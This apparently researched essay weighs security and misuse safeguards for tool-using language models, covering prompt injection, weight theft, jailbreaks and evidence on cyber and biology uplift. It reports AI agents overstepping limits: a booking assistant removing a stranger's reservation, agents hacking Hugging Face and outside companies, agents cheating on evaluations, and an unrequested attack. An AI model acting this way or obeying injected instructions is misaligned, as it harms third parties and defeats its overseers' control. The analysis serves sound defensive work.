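# Which security and misuse safeguards large language model developers should put first as their models gain tools

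## What tool access changes about security and misuse

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Tool access lets the model act through other software by calling functions, browsing the web, reading and writing files, or executing code. It can then send an email, delete a file or make a payment itself, whereas a model without tools can give bad advice that a person has to act on. Developers of the most capable models therefore have to guard against a wider range of harms than they did when their models only produced text. They also have to choose which safeguards (measures, inside the model or around it, that prevent, detect or limit harm) to build first.

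### Weights, tool calls and the agent loop

A model consists mainly of its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units; training repeatedly adjusts them until the model makes fewer mistakes. The weights are stored as numbers in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without the developer's safeguards. Some developers publish the files, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them private and let customers send requests to a server. Model security means protecting a model, its weights and the systems it runs on against theft, tampering and unauthorised use.

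Most people use models only as part of larger systems. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers can build safeguards into the model or the system.

A model with tools still only produces text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format, which other software then carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model runs nothing on its own. The customer's code, or Anthropic's servers, performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Because the request and the operation are separate steps, a check can always be placed between them.

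An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next, until the task ends. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a half-hour meeting next week with a colleague, Priya.

1. The surrounding software (developers call it the harness, or scaffolding) assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model answers with a tool call: search the mailbox for recent messages from Priya.
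3. The software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the prompt.
4. The model, now working from the longer prompt, requests the user's calendar for the days Priya mentioned, and the software adds that too.
5. The model requests an invitation for Tuesday at ten. The software sends it.
6. The model produces an ordinary message telling the user that the invitation has gone out. The message contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

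Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and notes that one user request might set off hundreds of tool calls. He writes that the software sends the conversation so far back to the model on every pass and condenses it when it grows too long. An email that came in at step 3 is therefore still part of the input at step 5. Codex also has a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what code run by a model can reach, but it covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

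Tool calls became a routine product feature in 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced on 13 June that developers could describe a function to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo and have the model return the details needed to run it. In one example, the model turned a request to ask Anya out for coffee into a call to a function named send_email. The developer's own code then ran the function (Willison, 2023). OpenAI warned that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to take in information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something. This advice has become hard to follow, because an assistant that reads incoming mail cannot confine itself to trusted text, and few users want to approve several hundred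 steps. Agents have also taken on longer work. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents can keep running for far longer. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in August that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own test infrastructure before they broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform.

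### Four threats to one meeting

A user may try to misuse the assistant, for example by having it send several thousand people invitations that lead to a fraudulent payment page. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Developers train the model to refuse such requests. They also add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs, outputs or both and block or escalate what looks harmful. Sometimes they add activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The user can try to get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model do what they should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers look for jailbreaks themselves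 through red-teaming, in which skilled people or other models try to defeat a safeguard. They can also restrict a risky capability to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, which is called vetted access.

Now suppose the user and Priya are both honest, but the mailbox also holds a message from a stranger with instructions hidden in it. The search at step 3 brings the message into the prompt, and the assistant forwards confidential mail to the stranger before it gets to the calendar. This attack is called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes nearly the same case and attributes it to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The model receives both as text in one prompt. Some developers train their models to rank instructions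 by source, and some run classifiers to detect planted instructions. Others set limits outside the model, such as letting the assistant send mail only to approved recipients.

Someone who steals a model's weights can train out its refusals and run it elsewhere without filters or logs. The original assistant keeps working as before, so its user notices nothing. Refusal training cannot prevent this theft, so developers need model security, which means giving few people access to the weights, hardening servers and closely monitoring data that leaves the building. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this protection on a scale of security levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states. An easier attack is to steal the secret keys with which an agent identifies itself to other services. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful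 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns about this kind of theft. Whoever holds the keys can act in the agent's name without needing the weights.

In the last case, nobody intends harm. Priya has no free half hour, so the assistant cancels her appointment with someone else to make one. This is an example of misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted. A similar real case came to light in Australia in August 2026. An assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and, according to Axios, reserved classes for its user months past the normal limit. When he later asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classifies the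 incident as specification gaming, which means meeting an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The safeguards here are alignment training, narrow permissions, sandboxes, monitoring, and human approval of consequential steps.

These safeguards overlap only in part. Narrow permissions help against both planted instructions and an overreaching model, because both do damage through what the assistant is allowed to access. They help much less against a user who wants to commit fraud from their own mailbox. A misuse classifier on the developer's servers doesn't help once someone else runs the weights on their own servers. The term "agentic security" can obscure these differences. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as protection where people deploy agents for benign purposes, and treats attackers' use of agents to hack as a separate risk. A company could therefore make real progress on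 "agent security" without making its models harder to misuse.

### What tools add to the danger

Tools let a model take actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an invitation to the wrong client, whereas people can ignore or correct a wrong answer in a chat. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that the gym assistant could not put the stranger back on the waiting list. The assistant's user had never explicitly approved the removal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends requiring confirmation before any irreversible step, but concedes that users may click through such prompts without reading them, in which case the confirmation creates only an illusion of oversight.

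Agents also hold credentials. The meeting assistant needs some access to mail and calendar, and whoever sets it up will be tempted to grant more than the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. This kind of attack, which security engineers call the confused deputy, also takes time to detect because the audit log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

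Untrusted text enters the prompt at every turn of the loop, through emails, web pages and tool results. If an agent keeps memory across sessions, a planted falsehood can affect its work weeks later. The Frontier Model Forum reports a rule of thumb from practitioners, the "lethal trifecta", which holds that the risk of losing private data rises sharply when an agent combines access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The meeting assistant has all three and could hardly do its job without them, but it could work with less of each by reading only mail from known senders and writing only to people on a list.

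One user can also run many agents, some of which create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. When these agents work in parallel and share context, reviewing their outputs one at a time becomes impractical. Running many agents also helps attackers, who no longer need a team. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of agents deliberately in the near future, according to Axios. He was describing OpenAI's own runaway agents at the time, so he based the forecast on behaviour he had seen agents show without instruction.

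Models are often less likely to refuse harmful requests when they have tools than when they only converse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises several studies that found agents more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. It concludes that safety depends on the prompts, tools and environment as well as on the model.

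Tools give defenders one advantage, because ordinary software can check a request to send a named file to a named address against a rule more easily than it can judge a paragraph of prose. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes models and harnesses, which fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the execution environment and tool access, which suit conventional controls that work the same way every time. Limits on the agent can also determine how much harm a successful attack does. An injection that does little in a tightly sandboxed agent could leak data from one with unrestricted access to the file system.

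### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sort measures against misuse by when they take effect, in a sequence they call the misuse chain. At the first stage, a person acquires the capabilities needed to do harm, and safeguards such as refusal training, filters, identity checks and a decision not to publish the weights limit those capabilities. At the second, the misuse has taken place and safeguards aim to reduce the harm, as when a spam filter catches a fraudulent invitation or a software company has already patched the flaw that an attack relies on. The third stage is the response, which includes closing accounts, prosecuting offenders and changing the rules. Some measures taken early help at this last stage. For example, a record that links an output to the user who requested it may not prevent the misuse, but it lets the police find that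 user.

Nearly every such measure also obstructs legitimate work, and Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh the two. They multiply a value ratio by a targetedness ratio:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

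The product is the harm a safeguard prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a figure above 1 favours the safeguard, before counting the cost of building it. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, that the average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as the average use does good, and that a filter blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of everything else. The value ratio is 0.1, the targetedness ratio is 90, and the product is 9. If the average misuse does only 10 times as much harm, the product drops to 0.09, and the same filter destroys about eleven times as much value as it saves. The result therefore depends heavily on how harmful the worst uses are, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

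Other things being equal, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at the later stages, where more of the context is visible. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone defending it, and the developer often cannot tell which. Anderljung and Hazell favour limits on capabilities where the harm is severe, later interventions work poorly, or the limit can be precise. Tool access strengthens the case for early limits in at least one respect. In 2023 a misuser generally had to combine a model's output with other capabilities, such as the means to send the text or run the code it wrote. An agent with the right tools supplies some of those itself, which leaves less time for anyone else to step in between the request and the harm. The chain fits less well when the agent itself overreaches, because there is nobody to deter, but limits on what it can reach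 still apply.

Most first-stage safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, users could switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer also cannot take back released weights if serious harm follows. Theft removes the same safeguards for whoever holds the copy, and the developer may not learn of the theft until someone is found using the model.

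## The case for putting security and misuse prevention first

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. Removing the refusals from Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, cost a few hundred dollars. People who want security to come first start from these facts and base several of their other arguments on them.

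### What a theft would undo

The argument's two premises are that capable attackers want the weights enough to try to steal them, and that the safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The second premise applies to much alignment work as well as to filters and logs. A thief can retrain a well-behaved model to misbehave, and many plans for using a model that might be misaligned rely on its developer running it cautiously and monitoring it closely. A government or company that steals a model to catch up probably won't slow down to take the same precautions.

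A frontier model is very valuable to a rival state. Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that data is extremely hard to protect against a well-resourced espionage effort, and that protecting model weights could take preparations well beyond commercial norms.

After a model's weights are stolen, filters on the original service still work against everyone who can't get the stolen copy. If an intelligence agency takes the weights and keeps them to itself, an ordinary fraudster still faces the developer's classifiers. The argument that theft defeats other safeguards is strongest when the thief is the misuser people fear most, or when the stolen copy is likely to leak further.

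### Security that a company can switch on

Security that would hold off a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states takes a long time to build. RAND researchers have suggested that some of the research alone might take five years. Stein-Perlman (2024), in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, calls this standard extreme security and thinks it too costly for companies to operate under before they need it. He wants them to have "extreme security optionality" first, meaning the ability to put extreme security in place quickly, for example within three months, and at a cost that would not force them to stop research.

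Stein-Perlman's deadline for securing model weights is when models can massively speed up AI research, because stolen weights would then help the thief build something stronger. In 2024 he thought this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. Some of the preparation can wait until then, since models that powerful should also be good at improving security. They will help much less with physical work that must be done in sequence, so he would start by building or refitting datacentres.

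A company could instead promise not to build a very dangerous model until it can secure the weights. Stein-Perlman does not object to this promise but doubts that it is enough, because a company that reaches the threshold without the right datacentres must either go ahead unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals continue. In a later post on AI Lab Watch, he makes the same complaint about companies' published security plans, which "aren't self-implementing".

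Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on using possibly misaligned models safely, takes a similar view in its advice to an imaginary developer called Magma. It recommends that Magma spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI greatly accelerates Magma's software research. The three main preparations are extreme security, raising awareness of the risks, and getting ready to have AI do safety research. Redwood also advises Magma to scale up its models aggressively during this period, so putting security first need not mean going slowly.

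This argument is weakest on timing. If models take another decade to speed up research much, building security early will have helped little. AI Lab Watch partly accounts for this by allowing a company to slow its security work if it is clearly going to be ready too soon.

### Keeping a lead

If a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival when it finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers, it can spend six of those months on the problem and still be ahead. But if the rival has a copy of the weights, that lead is gone, and the rival can use the same model to develop a successor while the company waits. Stein-Perlman therefore argues that once weights spread, American companies can't slow down on their own and keep a lead. Governments would also be unable to make any agreement that depends on few people having the technology. On this view, security provides time for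 alignment work, so people who worry mostly about misalignment have a reason to want security too.

It is less clear how much time strong security gains, because a rival that learns how the company trained the model may not need the weights. AI Lab Watch limits extreme security to weights and code, partly because protecting research secrets that strictly would stop staff from talking to outsiders and could make it harder for them to think clearly. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, raised the possibility that these secrets would be disproportionately important.

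Open-weight developers are also close behind. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On that evidence, preventing the theft of model weights delays the spread of a given hacking ability by around half a year, unless open-weight developers fall further behind or stop publishing. However, companies may have unreleased models that are further ahead, and half a year is still useful to a company that uses it for safety work.

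### Danger before release

Companies have tended to test their models for danger shortly before releasing them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, criticized this practice in its January 2025 *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, pointing out that a powerful model can do harm while its developer is still the only user. Someone can steal the model, or an employee can secretly misuse it. An agent that the company has assigned to research can pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging experiments or copying its own weights elsewhere. This could happen even during training. A check just before release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

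METR adds that a company can end the danger from a model's use by taking it off the market or telling staff to stop using it, but once trained, the model can be stolen even if nobody ever runs it again. METR therefore recommends that companies secure the weights they have before they develop anything more powerful, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and monitor what their own people and agents do.

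This is a good argument for model security and internal monitoring. It also partly supports putting alignment first, since one of the three dangers is a misaligned agent. It gives little support for filters on the public product. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms by outside users, but complains that companies neglect the earlier stages.

### What remains for misuse filters

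Nothing so far requires a company to filter what its customers ask for. AI Lab Watch does list misuse prevention as a priority. It recommends that once a model might have dangerous abilities, the company should keep the weights private, monitor queries, block suspicious ones and perhaps train the model to refuse. But Stein-Perlman says in a footnote that misuse prevention is one of two items whose cost-effectiveness he is unsure of, because "misuse has positive second-order effects". He doesn't elaborate, but presumably he means that limited harm early on would alert governments and companies in time to prevent something worse. If so, his doubt applies to misuse that is visible and fairly small, and is no reason to leave out filters against a biological attack.

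The better reason for early misuse prevention is timing. A person who wants to cause harm already has a motive, a target and the ability to act physically, so the model only has to supply whatever else they lack. To escape its developer's control, a model would seem to need much more, including an aim of its own, the ability to pursue it for a long time and a way to evade the people monitoring it. If that is right, models will be useful to criminals and terrorists some time before they are dangerous on their own, so developers should build safeguards against misuse first. The argument depends on what current models can do, and the best evidence on that comes from network attacks and biology.

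### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a simulated corporate network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

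A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the version Anthropic gave to selected partners was much stronger. With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could be luck. The result on the second network is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had finished that network before.

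The simulations fit a wider trend. AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the test was running out of tasks hard enough to measure further progress.

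These results show that a model can complete a long attack without human help, at least on a small and weakly defended network. They can't show how it would do against a well-defended one, because the test had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single score. But many real organisations have weakly defended networks, and a criminal can tolerate failing seven times out of ten. The first half of the timing argument therefore looks sound for cyberattacks.

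The second half, that loss of control comes later, has held up less well. In the summer or early autumn of 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber tests. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unrequested attack through other people's software. This behaviour is far less serious than a developer permanently losing the ability to stop its model. But an agent that can complete a network attack for a criminal can also do real damage when it exceeds its instructions, and in this field the two problems appeared within months of each other.

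### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology gives the timing argument a fairer test, because a model still needs a person to do the laboratory work. The worry is that a model could make a beginner competent at it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest randomised trial of this so far. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Neither group had an instructor or a written protocol.

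Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them got past nearly every intermediate step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62), so the models may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it.

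So few people finished the trial that it can't estimate the models' effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It didn't test trained biologists, and participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

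Models of the same generation helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

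One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by doing the work. Better models would change little if that were the only cause, but the models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

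Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks in November 2026 to see how much these mistakes mattered. In one of the hardest tasks, 56 people with models had apparently chosen the right materials on the computer, but only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent (12 in 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 in 56), and the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled people in the trial.

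Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think bear on real-world risk. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published one.

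Predictions deserve some caution here, since experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the people with access to models to complete the core sequence in the original trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

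One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), concludes from the experience that companies should build misuse safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The study took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Classifiers probably take months to build too, and a company that deploys them early has time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. The author accepts that a company might tolerate somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely, because it can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model.

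## The cases for putting alignment or society's defences first

Some critics think alignment should come first. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs on its Safeguards team under the title *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. The team builds classifiers and probes that check every turn of a conversation with the company's Opus models. A reader commented that most people who could do this work could do something even better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. Other critics think developers can do little about misuse from inside a model, or doubt that misuse and misalignment are separate problems.

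### Misuse as the smaller problem

The reader objected to work on misuse through a company's own service, where the company keeps the weights and can filter requests. They thought that misuse poses less risk than misalignment, and that this form of it is much closer to a solution, or at least to a cheap one. Filters on the service also can't stop people from downloading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, or from using stolen models, and the reader expected thieves to obtain powerful models by default. Most misuse through such services would involve other companies' models, which Anthropic's filters don't cover, whereas its alignment work might make several companies' models safer.

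As a hypothetical example, suppose misalignment makes up 80 per cent of the risk of an AI catastrophe and misuse 20 per cent. Suppose also that half of the misuse risk comes through companies' own services, and a quarter of that half through Anthropic's. Perfect filters at Anthropic would then remove 2.5 per cent of the total risk (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25), and less if the people they blocked moved to another company's model.

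Stein-Perlman made much the same case in August 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thinks developers largely know how to prevent misuse through their services. They only have to keep a model from adding to the help people can already get from open-weight, stolen or poorly guarded models. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and in the worst case companies could then stop offering the models widely. That would help much less against a misaligned model that had already copied itself to computers its developer couldn't find.

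Someone can put alignment first and still accept most of the case for protecting model weights. AI Lab Watch considers both misalignment and the theft of weights much larger problems than misuse through a service, and ones that companies are much less prepared for. Someone who shares this view would object only to spending heavily on filters for customers.

The expectation that people will notice misuse in time is more convincing for large-scale cybercrime than for a biological attack. Cybercrime on that scale would probably take many requests and leave many victims. A biological attack might give no such warning, because the first serious case could itself be the catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 of "a serious risk of a major attack" that could kill millions, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).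 His warning doesn't establish how likely such an attack is, but waiting for visible misuse would be a poor way to prevent one.

### Whether safeguards spread and transfer

Dave Orr, the leader of the Safeguards team, had posted the advertisement. He replied to the comment that Anthropic's safeguards can improve practices at other companies through a "race to the top", in which companies try to match each other on safety. He said Anthropic's work had meaningfully influenced him when he was at Google DeepMind. In the invented example, the same filters at every company would remove 10 per cent of the risk instead of 2.5 per cent.

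Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the first published protocols for handling severe risks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve had done so by 2025. It is harder to tell whether working safeguards spread as quickly as policies. In August 2025 AI Lab Watch credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence for their filters, but complained that Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its filters and called xAI's claims dubious. Orr said that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its research on safeguards, which would make copying easier.

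Another commenter thought the main reason to take the job was its transfer to misalignment. Methods for catching malicious users might also help catch misaligned models, and the work might help with policy too. Even a little transfer could matter a lot. If misalignment is 80 per cent of the risk, methods that removed a twentieth of it would be worth 4 percentage points, more than perfect misuse filters at one company would be. But the commenter still advised people worried about misalignment to prefer Anthropic's alignment team by default, unless they had a particular advantage in safeguards work or an especially exciting safeguards project.

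Alignment work can also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a criminal. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they recommend robustness, good governance and AI control (limiting and monitoring a model in case it is misaligned). If they are right, a company that solves alignment before addressing misuse could make its models more dangerous in the meantime.

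When the reader was writing, the danger from misalignment was mostly a prediction. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible", and noted that Anthropic's safety policy had so far come into force mainly because of misuse. Later evidence gives the reader's view more support. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described misbehaviour that would ultimately be catastrophic if left unsolved, though it attributed this to a mix of habits from training, not to coherent goals or deliberate sabotage. A few months later the AI Safety Newsletter reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be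 secure.

Open-weight models make one company's filters less useful, but they don't make misuse a smaller problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argued in August 2026 that if the leading closed models were aligned, their developers would have some months to prepare before open-weight models became equally dangerous. It expressed more concern about people misusing the open models. Open-weight models therefore strengthen the case for defences that work whatever model an attacker uses.

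### Defending the inbox instead of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that case in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on the context in which it is used, which is information the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious file or web page.

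Suppose a project manager asks a model for an email telling a colleague that the deadline has moved to Friday and that she should open the attached schedule. A criminal makes the same request, word for word, but plans to attach malware. The model can't see either attachment, so no amount of training could teach it to refuse the criminal without also refusing the manager.

This is a special case of the arithmetic that Anderljung and Hazell proposed for weighing safeguards. A filter that can't distinguish misuse from legitimate use blocks the same share of each, so the first part of its targetedness ratio is 1. If being blocked also matters equally to both kinds of user, the filter is worth having only when the misuse does more total harm than the legitimate use does good. That clearly rules out blocking ordinary email but supports blocking sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever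 asks for them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for such images. Many developers also refuse to produce any nude images, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, and AI as Normal Technology describes this as a worthwhile trade.

An email provider is better placed than the model to catch a malicious email, because it can scan the attachment and check links against a list of known malicious sites, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse at the places where attackers use a model's output. They also want outside groups to lead red-teaming, to find out early what attackers will soon be able to do. A developer has little reason to build the best possible hacking system out of its own model if it cannot then stop others doing the same.

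Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves developers with one important job, reviewing accounts after the fact. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together, and perhaps at an attack that has already happened, instead of judging a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than making the model safe. The prospect of losing an account or going to prison may also deter some people.

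A newer kind of filter weakens their argument a little. In June 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic was changing one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, as requests about cyberattacks and biology already did. A fallback inconveniences a legitimate user less than a refusal would. It could still stop someone whose misuse requires the stronger model, so such a filter might be worth having even if it flags legitimate users just as often. It does nothing against phishing, because the older model can also write a convincing email.

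### What an agent knows about a phishing campaign

Now suppose the criminal gives the whole job to an agent with a browser, a file system and a mailbox. The agent looks up a company's employees, writes to each of them, sets up a copy of the company's login page and sorts the passwords that arrive. By the end, its prompt contains the fake page and the stolen passwords, so both the agent and a classifier that reads the whole record have the context that would reveal the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to warn when models could automate such a chain of steps, and the simulated network attacks that AISI reported in 2026 came close to being that warning.

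The criminal can respond by splitting up the work. An agent writes the emails, the criminal builds the page without help, and neither the agent nor its developer has the information to connect the two. The criminal then loses some of the advantage of using an agent, because a person again has to plan and connect the steps. Tool access therefore weakens the argument from missing context most when attackers want everything automated, and hardly at all when they want help with only one harmless-looking part.

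Even a complete record may not show whether the user has permission. Companies hire security testers to send fake phishing emails to their staff, and an agent working for a tester would take nearly the same steps as one working for a thief. The agent could ask for proof of permission, but a thief could forge it. The *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* advertisement calls it "extremely hard" to tell legitimate security work from attacks, and says that the team has to combine the prompt and response with signals about the account. Those signals come from outside the conversation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

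The added context is more useful when the user is honest. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a function, H_a, that takes an agent's next action, the steps so far and the original objective, and returns 1 if the action properly serves the task and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and the assistant searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records and is still working on recipes, but the search scores 0. A healthcare assistant making the same search could score 1. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the more drastic example of an agent that deletes a company's live database to free up storage space.

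Both papers call these failures "capability misuse", although nobody in them intends harm. An agent normally has all the information that H_a requires, so in principle the agent, or a monitor reading the same record, could catch both mistakes. But H_a compares an action with the user's objective, and if that objective is to steal passwords, an email that tricks an employee serves it. Without a further check on the objective, this kind of context helps much more against overreaching agents than against malicious users.

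Safeguards also have to use the context available to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that filters and refusals work best on a single harmful request, and far less well when the harm emerges only over a long series of actions. It describes restricting access to the most capable models and widening it in stages as more promising, but warns that this gives the developer no control over what people do with an agent once they have access.

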